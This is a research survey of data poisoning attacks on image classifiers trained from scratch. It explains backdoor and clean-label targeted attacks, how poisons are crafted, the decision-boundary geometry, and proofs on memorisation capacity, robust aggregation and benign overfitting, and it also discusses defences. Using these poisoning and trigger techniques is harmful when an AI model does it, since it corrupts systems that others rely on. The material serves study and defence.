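# Data poisoning of overparameterised networks trained from scratch: the role of decision boundary geometry

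## What poisoning does to a network trained from scratch

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or inserts some of a model's training examples so that the trained model errs in a way that suits the attacker. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers often gather training images from the open web, where anyone can post, and an attacker may need to control only a tiny share of them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired domain names that the dataset pointed to.

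A poisoned network can fit the altered examples and still classify ordinary test images about as well as it would have without the poisoning. One geometric explanation is that a large network has enough capacity to change its output near individual training points without changing it elsewhere.

### Decision regions and spare capacity

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with mangoes that a buyer judges by colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier labels part of the square "good". That part is the decision region for "good", and its edge is the decision boundary. A mango's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary.

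Images work the same way in more dimensions. CIFAR-10, a benchmark used in many poisoning experiments, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks. With three colour values per pixel, each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a trained network divides that space into ten decision regions. A region need not be a single piece or have a smooth edge.

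Training from scratch starts with random weights in every layer and adjusts them in small steps, each reducing the error on a few examples. A network is overparameterised when it has more capacity than it needs to fit its training set perfectly. Interpolation means fitting every training label, including wrong ones. Memorisation is the narrower case of fitting an example whose label the rest of the data does not support.

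Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the then-usual explanation for why large networks did well on new data. It held that their architecture, or the regularisation in their training (any device that discourages complicated fits), kept them from fitting noise. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. A small Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters or about 33 per training image, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but scored between 85.75% and 89.31% on test images, depending on the regularisation. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception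 network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions, so the existence of such a fit is not very surprising. For CIFAR-10 this comes to 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of what the small Inception network had. It was more surprising that ordinary training found the fit, and took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. Regularisation did not reliably prevent it. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, an older network (AlexNet) failed to converge on random labels, but Inception still converged.

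The intermediate runs are more relevant to poisoning. When only a fraction of the images had random labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the fraction. Poisoners, however, work with much smaller fractions, often one example in a hundred or fewer.

Ten years later there is still no agreed explanation of why interpolation does so little harm. Classical theory bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the model class, but for classes as large as deep networks the bounds are vacuous. Researchers have since proposed that training favours the simplest of the many solutions that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects simplicity in this sense with good performance on new data. This open question matters for poisoning because explaining how a network absorbs a few hostile examples harmlessly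 would partly explain why interpolation is harmless.

### Two attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning attacks by objective. Availability attacks degrade a model's performance on all inputs, and they usually show up in routine performance metrics. Backdoor and targeted attacks change the output only on inputs the attacker cares about. Both are designed to preserve clean accuracy, as the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also notes.

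The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They took photographs of traffic signs, stamped a trigger, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of some stop signs, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training data. The resulting detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered copies, and classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. It also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a Post-it note on it. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) requires by definition that a trigger leave the true label unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does.

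Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer outsources training, so their attacker could also change the training procedure. Current work often assumes a much weaker attacker. In *SCR* (2026), the attacker contributes data and can alter some images and, where the attack needs it, their labels, but has no control over the model or its training. This is the relevant attacker when the owner trains the network from scratch.

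A clean-label attacker cannot change the labels. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the targeted form of the attack with a photograph of a parrot that the attacker wants a future classifier to classify as a dog. The attacker slightly alters a small share of the training images, for instance pictures of dogs, which still look like dogs and keep the label "dog". The victim then trains a network from scratch on the whole set. The network classifies an eagle, an owl and a lovebird as birds, but it classifies the parrot as a dog, even though nobody has altered the parrot's photograph.

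The restriction to clean labels rules out a trivial attack. Since deep networks can fit arbitrary training data, as the random-label experiment showed, an unconstrained attacker could add the parrot to the training set with the label "dog". Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Witches' Brew* and exclude such attacks. Their attacker may change only a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%, and each by at most a fixed amount per pixel (up to 16 on the 255-point brightness scale). The attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its initial weights, the order in which it will see the examples, or the random crops and flips applied to them. On CIFAR-10, a poison budget of 1% means 500 images. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on the size of the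 training set, so percentages do not carry over well between datasets.

Clean-label poisons, which alter an image but not its label, have varied in how noticeable they are. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that some early methods visibly distorted the images. But Han and colleagues report a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons.

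Researchers count a targeted attack as successful only if the network gives the target the label the attacker chose. Because one training run may succeed by luck, they repeat the training from new random weights. Geiping and colleagues, for example, train eight new networks for each of ten targets and average the results. For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that receive the chosen label. Either figure means little without the network's accuracy on clean inputs.

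### Why training from scratch is harder to attack

Much of the early clean-label work studied attacks on fine-tuning, in which the victim adapts someone else's trained network to a new task. The simplest version freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features, and the last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in feature space. The attacker can compute f and use it to design the poisoned images.

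Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did so with a method called feature collision. Given a target t and an innocent base image b from another class, they looked for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison close to the target in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the base image, with β setting the balance. When the last layer is retrained to fit the poison's label, the poison falls on that label's side of the decision boundary, and the target ends up there too. On a task of telling dogs from fish, a single poison caused the target to be misclassified in all 1,099 trials. On average, test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points and the boundary rotated by 23 degrees. Spare capacity contributed even when only the last layer was retrained, because that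 layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training examples and was certain to fit them all.

The single poison stopped working once every layer could change, in an experiment on CIFAR-10 where Shafahi and colleagues still started from pretrained weights rather than training from scratch. The early layers adjusted until the poison's features sat among those of its own class again, and the target's features stayed where they were. The attack worked again, in a bit more than half of the attempts, when the researchers used about fifty poisons with a faint overlay of the target on each. The final boundary again barely moved, but the target's features shifted across it. The decision regions in image space can therefore change even when the boundary in feature space stays still, and the regions in image space are what matter for a network that learns its own features.

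Training from scratch removes even the pretrained starting point, so the victim's features do not yet exist when the attacker prepares the poisons, and they will depend on random choices the attacker cannot see. Huang and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested optimisations. The outer one chooses poisons X to minimise the loss L(t, chosen label; θ*(X)), and the inner one produces the weights θ*(X) by training on data containing X. Solving this exactly would mean working backwards through an entire training run, which is intractable for deep networks. Feature-collision poisons never succeeded in their from-scratch trials. Their own method, which approximates the nested problem using several stand-in networks, was the first clean-label attack to work in that setting.

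A backdoor with wrong labels largely avoids this difficulty. The training data contains the trigger paired with the attacker's label, so the network can learn to detect the trigger while it learns everything else. In a backdoored digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to do nothing but recognise the trigger.

### Why validation misses both attacks

Suppose that a model has 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images and that the target happens to be among them. If the attack succeeds, one prediction changes, and measured accuracy moves by 1/10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. The standard error of the measurement, which comes from the luck of which 10,000 images the test set contains, is

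√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or about 0.22 percentage points. Some 22 predictions would have to change for the worse before the drop equalled one standard error.

A bigger test set makes the attack harder to detect, because the effect of one image on measured accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of test images, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Comparing the model with a second one on the same images would remove the sampling error, but two training runs from different random weights disagree on some images even without poisoning. The target is also usually not in the test set, so misclassifying it doesn't change measured accuracy at all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that defenders should work out in advance which inputs are most vulnerable, because targeted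 attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level".

A backdoor may affect every stop sign with a sticker, which is a great many possible inputs, but clean validation data contain no stickers. The test therefore misses the fault however many clean images it includes, so sampling error is not the cause. Training accuracy does not reveal the fault either, since the network fits the poisons along with the rest, as Manoj and Blum point out. If the owner split the validation set off from the contaminated data, the test would even count the backdoor's predictions as correct, because the triggered images would carry the attacker's label.

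### The geometric explanation as three claims

Let h be the network that clean data would have produced, h′ the poisoned network, and A the altered region, meaning the set of inputs to which h and h′ give different labels. The geometric explanation then comes to this:

1. The network can fit the poisons: h′ gives each of them its training label.
2. The fit stays local: ordinary inputs rarely fall in A, so clean accuracy holds.
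3. The target, or nearly every triggered input, falls inside A and receives the attacker's label there.

These claims can fail separately. Networks trained on purely random labels fit all of them, but the fit is not local. The failure was different in the experiment that trained all layers, where the network fitted the single poison but still classified the target correctly.

Fitting is the easiest of the three to establish for mislabelled poisons, because experiments have shown that networks can fit random labels. For clean-label poisons, fitting may be so easy that it explains little. A network may not need to memorise a slightly altered image of a dog labelled "dog", unless a clean network would have put that image in the target's class, as with a feature-collision poison.

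Locality can mean that A is improbable under clean data, or that A is confined to a tight pocket around each poison. The accuracy figures require only that A be improbable, because clean accuracy cannot change by more than the probability that an ordinary input lands in A. In a backdoor attack triggered by stickers on stop signs, the stickered signs are as varied as stop signs themselves, and the attacker controls, in the words of Han and colleagues, "a whole region of input space rather than a single point". Such a region can have almost no probability under clean data and still extend far from any one training example. Manoj and Blum describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one", which is rather different from learning thousands of small pockets.

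The explanation of a targeted clean-label attack depends mostly on the claim that the target falls inside A. The poisoned dogs differ from ordinary dogs by a few per cent of the brightness range at each pixel, so in image space they are close to other dogs and far from the parrot. A small pocket around each of them would not contain the parrot. Either the altered region extends well beyond such pockets and somehow misses the other birds on the way, or the poisons affect the target through the features they cause the network to learn.

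## Proofs that spare capacity makes backdoors possible

In some simple models of backdoor attacks with wrong labels, all three claims provably hold at once. Manoj and Blum study two classes, −1 and +1, and a learner that picks its classifier from a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers. They assume that one member of the family, h\*, labels every input correctly.

The attacker knows h\* and the distribution of the clean data, and chooses a target label for triggered inputs, a number m of poisons and a patch function. The patch function turns an input x into its triggered version without changing the true label, so h\*(patch(x)) = h\*(x) for every x that the clean data can contain. The attacker then draws m random examples of the other class, applies the patch, attaches the target label and adds the results to the training set. The learner picks the classifier in its family that makes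 the fewest errors on the combined set (empirical risk minimisation).

The attack succeeds if two conditions hold for any number of clean examples. Some classifier in the family must fit the combined set without error, and, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned classifier must give the chosen label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of triggered inputs from the other class. Clean accuracy needs no separate condition, because a classifier that perfectly fits a clean sample large enough for the family also does well on new clean inputs.

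### An example in three coordinates

Suppose each input has three coordinates. In the clean data, x₁ lies between 1 and 2 in absolute value, x₂ varies without affecting the label, and x₃ is always 0. The true label is the sign of x₁. The trigger sets x₃ to 1, which doesn't change the true label, and the attacker wants the model to classify triggered negatives as positive.

A linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight and takes the sign of the weighted sum. Since x₃ is 0 in every clean example, the clean data place no constraint on its weight, and the poisons can determine it. The classifier sign(x₁ + 3x₃) fits all the clean and all the poisoned examples:

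| Input | x₁ | x₃ | x₁ + 3x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 | + |
| Clean negative | −2 to −1 | 0 | −2 to −1 | − |
| Triggered negative | −2 to −1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | + |

It labels every triggered negative as positive, including those not in the training set, and matches the correct classifier on every clean input.

The altered region consists of the points where x₁ and x₁ + 3x₃ have opposite signs. For positive x₃ this is the wedge −3x₃ < x₁ < 0, with a mirror image for negative x₃. The wedge contains all the triggered negatives and no clean input, so clean accuracy does not change. The backdoor stays hidden because clean data never vary in the direction of x₃. The wedge widens without limit as x₃ grows and includes points very far from any training example, such as (−200, 0, 100), so it is much larger than a small pocket around each poison.

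### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum generalise the example with a quantity that they call memorisation capacity. Take k separate, non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ. The family can memorise them on top of h\* if, for every way of assigning labels b₁ to bₖ to the sets, it contains a classifier ĥ such that

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h\*(x)] = 1 for clean x.

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. The sets must have zero probability under the clean distribution, because ĥ must be able to contradict h\* on each set while agreeing with it on clean data. Each set may contain infinitely many inputs, so this kind of memorisation is broader than fitting single training examples. The capacity cannot exceed the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

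If clean data occupy only s of the d dimensions of the input space, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. In the example, this lower bound is 3 − 2 = 1.

A capacity of at least 1 is enough for a backdoor if one of the permitted patches produces the memorisable set. Some classifier then fits both the clean examples and the poisons, so the learner reaches zero training error. Standard learning theory implies that a classifier with zero error on enough random clean examples will have low error on new clean inputs. For the same reason, if it also has zero error on enough random triggered examples, it will give nearly all new triggered inputs the attacker's label. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

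Non-zero capacity is also necessary. Suppose an attack succeeded with zero capacity. If the triggered inputs had positive probability under clean data, mislabelling nearly all of them would lower clean accuracy by a fixed amount, which a large enough clean sample would rule out. The triggered inputs must therefore have probability zero. But h\* gives them one label and the learned classifier gives them the other, so the family can label them either way. Its capacity is then at least 1, which contradicts the assumption.

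The necessity result offers limited reassurance because it rules out only attacks that succeed to any desired accuracy, and an attacker may accept less. It does not rule out attacks that slightly reduce clean accuracy, such as the one in *BadNets*, which reduced it by 0.7 percentage points.

Memorisation capacity depends on the data as well as the classifier. Manoj and Blum show that linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of zero when the clean data fill a solid convex region of the input space, however many dimensions it has. A linear classifier that is right almost everywhere in such a region must have the correct boundary, so an attacker can't move the boundary to add a backdoor without causing errors on clean data.

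Their last example is the closest to the idea of small decision regions. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes s times along the interval, and the learner's classifiers can change label up to d times. Giving one isolated point the wrong label takes two changes, one on each side, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. A learner that can make seven changes when the truth has one could mislabel three isolated points without losing accuracy. Such pockets would make poor backdoors, even though the definition allows them. Clean data fill the whole interval, so a classifier with perfect accuracy on clean data can be wrong only at a few single points. The patch would have to send every input to one of those points, which a sticker on a stop sign does not do.

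### Number of poisons and share of the data

The sufficient number of poisons is of order

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where VC is the VC dimension of the family. The size of the clean training set does not appear, so the poisons can be a vanishing share of the data as long as there are enough of them.

The three-coordinate example shows why. Among classifiers of the form sign(x₁ + c·x₃), the worst case for the attacker is that the learner picks the smallest c that fits the poisons. If the most negative poison has x₁ = −1.9, then c is just above 1.9, and the backdoor fails on triggered inputs with x₁ below about −1.9. When x₁ is spread evenly between −2 and −1, the expected share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails is 1/(m + 1) with m poisons. With 99 poisons it is 1%, however many clean examples there are, because clean examples don't affect c.

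The number of poisons required can be impractically large. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10-sized images, the VC dimension is 3,073. With ε and δ both at 0.05 and the unstated constant factor taken as 1, the formula gives about 61,500 poisons, more than the 50,000 images in the training set. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) raise this objection and prove that a single poison can be enough.

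Their poison is a long vector in a random direction with the attacker's label. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean examples, so they barely affect the classifier's weight in that direction, and a long enough poison outweighs them. If the direction is completely unused, as x₃ was, the poison doesn't need to be very long, and the poisoned linear classifier gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as one trained without the poison.

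To succeed with so few poisons, the attacker needs a large trigger. On CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into vehicles and animals, one poison made the model give the attacker's label to every triggered test image. The trigger, as a vector, was about four times as long as the longest clean image. A picture probably could not keep its true label after a change that large, so this is arguably not a backdoor by Manoj and Blum's definition.

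### Random triggers

In the three-coordinate example the attacker needs to know that x₃ is unused. Manoj and Blum prove that with enough dimensions this knowledge is unnecessary, because a random direction will do. Suppose that clean data occupy an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and that every clean input is at least a distance γ from the true boundary. The trigger adds a random vector of length 1. The part of it that lies within the data's subspace has a length of roughly √(s/d). When that is below γ, the trigger cannot push a clean input across the true boundary, so true labels survive. Nearly all of the rest lies in unused directions, where the poisons can determine the weights. This works with probability at least 1 − δ if

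d ≥ Ω(s log(s/δ)/γ²),

where Ω means "at least some constant times". Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, his doctoral thesis, weakens the condition to d ≥ Ω((s + log(1/δ))/γ²). For s = 20, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, with both constants taken as 1, the required number of dimensions falls from about 3,800 to about 615. For comparison, CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions.

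In this theorem, overparameterisation means unused input dimensions. A linear classifier has one weight per input dimension, so the only way to add weights is to add dimensions. Widening a deep network adds weights without changing the dimension of its input images, so the theorem does not predict how width affects an attack.

Natural images also rarely leave a direction completely unused, apart from special cases such as pixels that are always blank. A direction in which they vary little is a realistic substitute. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse regularised linear models on data that vary in every direction. They prove for squared-error loss that a trigger of given strength does the most damage along the direction in which the data vary least. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to tell CIFAR-10's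 aeroplanes from its cars with 5% of the data poisoned.

They also found that a stronger trigger in the training data can make the attack weaker. If α is the strength of the training trigger, the weight that the model learns for the trigger direction follows a curve of the form

aα / (b + cα²),

with a, b and c positive constants, so it rises to a peak and then falls. The three-coordinate example makes this plausible. If the poisons had x₃ = 10 instead of 1, a weight of 0.3 would fit them as well as a weight of 3 did before, and regularisation favours the smaller weight. A test-time trigger of x₃ = 1 would then raise the weighted sum by only 0.3 and flip nothing. Attack success in the ResNet-18 also peaked at an intermediate strength.

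### A margin can expose the poisons

The attacks above depend on the learner accepting any classifier that fits the data. Manoj and Blum also give a case in which a stricter learner detects the attack. Suppose the clean data have margin γ and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The learner requires y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example, where w is the weight vector, and also requires ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ. The first condition makes the margin at least 1/‖w‖, so the two conditions together require a margin of at least γ.

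If the training set contains enough poisons, no permitted classifier can fit it. By the usual generalisation argument, a classifier that fit it would also meet the requirement on some clean negative x and on its triggered version. Then ⟨w, x⟩ ≤ −1 and ⟨w, patch(x)⟩ ≥ 1, so the trigger must raise the score by at least 2. A trigger of length at most γ can do this only if ‖w‖ ≥ 2/γ, which is twice the permitted length. The training loss therefore stays above zero, and an owner who expected a perfect fit has reason to suspect the data.

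In the three-coordinate example, the margin and the trigger both have length 1. The clean classifier has weights (1, 0, 0), of length 1, which is just permitted. The backdoored classifier has weights (1, 0, 3), of length √10, or about 3.2. The backdoor does not lower clean accuracy, but it reduces the margin over the training set by more than two-thirds.

This defence requires the owner to know the clean margin beforehand, and the argument does not cover triggers at least twice as long as the margin. Manoj and Blum prove a related result for adversarial training, in which the learner minimises the worst loss that any permitted patch could cause. If the final loss is low, the classifier resists the backdoor, and if it is high, the owner can reject the data. In a trial on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. This method also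 requires the owner to know what kinds of patch to expect.

### High dimension and robust training

Other defences limit how much any single example can influence training. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies these defences for linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned examples.

Without a defence, an attacker can produce any model they want with one poisoned example. Training stops where the gradients of the loss on the individual examples add up to zero, so the attacker needs an example whose gradient cancels all the others at the desired model θ. In linear regression, the gradient of the squared error is (θ·x − y)x, so if the required gradient is g, the attacker can use the example x = g with label y = θ·g − 1. This x may be enormous, in which case a limit on input values would forbid it.

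Robust aggregation prevents this by replacing the average gradient with something less sensitive to extremes. One version, the clipped mean, shortens every gradient that exceeds a set length. Another, the geometric median, takes the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. A single poison then has no more pull than an honest example. In high dimension, however, honest examples pull in nearly perpendicular directions and largely cancel out. Hoang shows that if their features spread evenly in all directions, their average pull, on a scale where one example can pull with a strength of at most 1, is expected to be no more than 12/√D. Poisons can all pull the same way. They prevail when P is at least 13H/√D, which leaves some room for chance, or equivalently when

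D ≥ 169 H²/P².

With 10,000 honest examples and 100 poisons, this gives D ≥ 1.69 million. The theorem does not cover a dataset that small, however, because it also requires H ≥ 6,272·D·ln D. For 1.69 million parameters, that means about 150 billion honest examples and, at the same ratio, 1.5 billion poisons. A variant for smaller datasets requires P ≥ 728√(H ln D), or about 276,000 poisons for the 10,000 honest examples. The bound of 1.69 million therefore applies to a ratio of one poison to a hundred honest examples only when data are extremely plentiful.

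The extra condition also means that the main theorem applies to models with thousands of honest examples per parameter, which are the opposite of overparameterised. High dimension helps the attacker there by diluting the honest examples, without any need for an unused direction. Hoang proves only that training would stay at the attacker's model if it got there, and leaves open whether it would get there. His simulations suggest that the danger begins well before the theorem applies. With 5,000 honest examples, two poisons seriously damaged linear regression under another robust rule, though in these simulations the attacker inserted harmful gradients directly instead of training examples.

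### What training finds

The results on memorisation capacity have a similar gap. They show that a family contains a backdoored classifier and that a learner that minimises training error over the whole family will pick one, but gradient descent on a deep network might settle on a different classifier. Manoj and Blum note that their results do not automatically extend to neural networks, because VC dimension does not explain how networks generalise. For example, the two-layer network that can fit any labelling of CIFAR-10 has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the formula would require more poisons than there are images, but backdoors in real networks need far fewer.

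Two more recent analyses follow training more closely. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a model with a single adjustable feature:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The data form two Gaussian clouds, and the attacker shifts and relabels a share π of one of them. On clean data the best β is zero. Poisons make it negative, which turns the squared term into a detector for inputs that lie far along the direction u. As π shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate grows as π^(−1/2) if the model cannot use this term, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can and u points along the trigger. With a hundredth of the poisons, the attacker therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong without the term and about 3.2 times as strong with it. In both cases clean accuracy changes only by order π².

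Seddik and Seddik assumed that u was the trigger direction. When they instead trained u by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60–95% of the maximum. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, weaker triggers were enough to create a backdoor when the features were learned than when they were frozen. This difference is also relevant to kernel models.

In this model the share of poisons matters again, because clean data vary along the trigger direction and counteract the change. Seddik and Seddik relate their result to a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model is nearly constant regardless of the model's size. The match is only partial, because if the number of poisons stays fixed while the clean data grow a hundredfold, Seddik and Seddik's formula still requires a trigger 3.2 times as strong. In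 Manoj and Blum's formula, the number of poisons stays fixed as the data grow, but that number increases with the VC dimension and so, in general, with the size of the model.

Peinemann and colleagues extend their one-poison attack to deep networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They assume very wide layers without bias terms, and weights that stay close to their random starting values. Under those conditions, gradient-based training eventually fits a sufficiently long poison p. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so adding a large multiple α of the poison to any input x gives

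f(x + αp) = α·f(p + x/α).

As α grows, x/α shrinks towards zero, and the network responds almost as it would to the poison alone. The same property gives an input and all its positive multiples the same label, so every decision region of such a network extends outwards from the origin without end and cannot be a small pocket.

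## Proofs about the neighbourhood of a memorised point

The backdoor proofs rely on directions in which clean data do not vary. Another line of theory studies the neighbourhood of a mislabelled training point. It mostly concerns label noise, in which wrong labels arise at random, and it comes closest to the idea that a network confines each memorised error to a small region.

Overfitting is called benign when a model fits wrong training labels exactly and still does well on new data. Suppose a training set contains 50 mislabelled points, and fitting each one changes the model's output only in a region that holds one millionth of the data. At most 50 × 0.000001 = 0.00005 of new inputs fall in these regions, so accuracy drops by at most 0.005 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is half a prediction, and the standard error of 0.22 points is more than 40 times as large.

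### Interpolating without losing accuracy

The simplest interpolating classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training example. A mislabelled example sets the prediction throughout the area where it is the nearest, so if 10% of labels are wrong, about 10% of predictions are wrong too. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) uses this classifier as a classic example of overfitting that is "tempered" rather than benign, meaning that the damage is proportional to the noise.

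Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, constructed two interpolating classifiers that do better than the nearest-neighbour rule. The first divides the input space into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) with training examples at the corners, and averages the corner labels according to how close the input is to each corner. If one corner has a wrong label, the prediction is wrong only where that corner has more than half the weight. That region is a quarter of a triangle, and 1/2ᵈ of the equivalent shape in d dimensions. In ten dimensions it is 1/1,024, compared with about a tenth for the nearest-neighbour rule.

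The second classifier takes a weighted vote among the k nearest training examples. An example's weight is t^(−δ), where t is its distance from the input divided by the input's distance to the (k + 1)th nearest example. The weight becomes infinite as t approaches zero, so the classifier reproduces every training label. A short distance from a mislabelled example, the other neighbours outvote it.

Suppose there are ten dimensions, δ = 2 and 101 neighbours, one of them mislabelled. If the neighbours are evenly spread, the 100 correct ones have an average weight of 10/(10 − 2) = 1.25 and a total weight of about 125. The classifier predicts the wrong label only where t⁻² exceeds 125, so t must be below 0.089. A ball of that relative radius occupies 0.089¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, of the volume that contains the neighbours. Belkin and colleagues proved that with a suitable k, and under standard smoothness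 conditions, the error of this classifier approaches the lowest possible as the amount of data grows.

Neither construction is a neural network, and the evidence on networks is mixed. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that two-layer networks overfit benignly in a simple noisy problem if the number of dimensions is at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. If the constant is 1, this condition would require about 27 billion dimensions for 50,000 examples, but CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. In one dimension, the overfitting was only tempered.

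Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, proved that fitting noise increases the error of a linear classifier when the number of parameters is only a fixed multiple of the number of examples, and that more data do not remove this increase. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 60% of the labels flipped, far more than most poison budgets allow. Validation accuracy rose and then fell steeply as the network fitted the wrong labels.

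The most recent result covers an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks a network at random from all those that fit the training data. They assume that a much smaller network could compute the true function. Adding a narrow spike to that function at each corrupted point gives a fairly small network that fits all the training data, and a great many settings of the large network's weights behave almost identically to it. A random draw therefore probably gives an accurate network.

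Madhow and Wang use the spikes only in the proof and do not claim that the chosen network contains any. Their learner is not gradient descent. When a constant share ε of labels is corrupt, their error bound is of order Wε, where W is the network's width. With 1% corrupt labels and a width of 100, Wε is already 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is well below 1/W.

### Errors close to every input

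Even benign overfitting can leave a classifier with errors very close to inputs that it classifies correctly. Belkin and colleagues suggested that memorised noise is one source of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In their account, each mislabelled training point has a small "basin of attraction" in which the classifier is wrong.

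The proof assumes that the data have positive density throughout a bounded region, that every point in the region has some chance of being mislabelled, and that the classifier interpolates and becomes accurate as the data grow. The total probability of the misclassified inputs then shrinks to zero. Yet for any distance ε > 0, a large enough training set leaves every point of the region within 2ε of an error. This is because the region can be covered by finitely many balls of radius ε, each with positive probability. With enough data, each ball will contain a mislabelled training point, which the classifier gets wrong because it interpolates.

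Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, worked out how much data is enough. They define adversarial error at radius r as the probability that a random input has a misclassified point within distance r. Their first theorem has these conditions:

- K balls of radius ρ together hold at least a share c₁ of the data. The rest may lie anywhere.
- Each ball holds at least c₂/K of the data, where c₂ is at most c₁. This ensures that a training set of reasonable size reaches every ball.
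- All the data in a ball have the same true label, so a wrong label there is wrong for the whole ball.
- Noise flips each training label independently with probability η.
- The classifier fits every training label, including the flipped ones.

If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ (K / (η c₂)) · ln(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the adversarial error at radius 2ρ is at least c₁.

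The proof is a quantitative version of Belkin and colleagues' argument. A random training example lands in a given ball and has its label flipped with probability at least ηc₂/K. The probability that none of the m examples does both is therefore at most exp(−ηc₂m/K), which the condition on m makes at most δ/K. By a union bound over the K balls, the probability that at least one ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every input in the balls is within 2ρ of a mislabelled example, because two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart.

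With 100 balls, c₂ = 0.9, 1% of labels flipped and δ = 0.05, the bound is

100/(0.01 × 0.9) × ln(2,000) ≈ 11,111 × 7.60 ≈ 84,500 examples.

About 845 of the examples would have wrong labels. At least 90% of inputs would then have an error within 2ρ, even if the classifier made no mistakes on ordinary test data. With 10% of labels flipped, about 8,450 examples would be enough.

The theorem holds whatever the size of the misclassified regions around mislabelled training points. Sanyal and colleagues point out that it applies even to a classifier that is wrong only at the points themselves. It therefore cannot show whether real networks form small regions around these points.

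Another of their results shows that adversarial error depends on which rules the learner can represent. The inputs are numbers close to integers, and the true label depends on whether the sum of certain binary digits of the nearest integer is odd. A learner restricted to rules of this kind cannot fit the flipped labels, and with enough data its best rule is correct everywhere and has no adversarial error at radii below 1/4. A learner that may use any collection of intervals can fit every flipped label with a tiny interval and still make no test errors, but with enough data its adversarial error is at least 10% at any radius, however small.

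### Experiments with noisy labels

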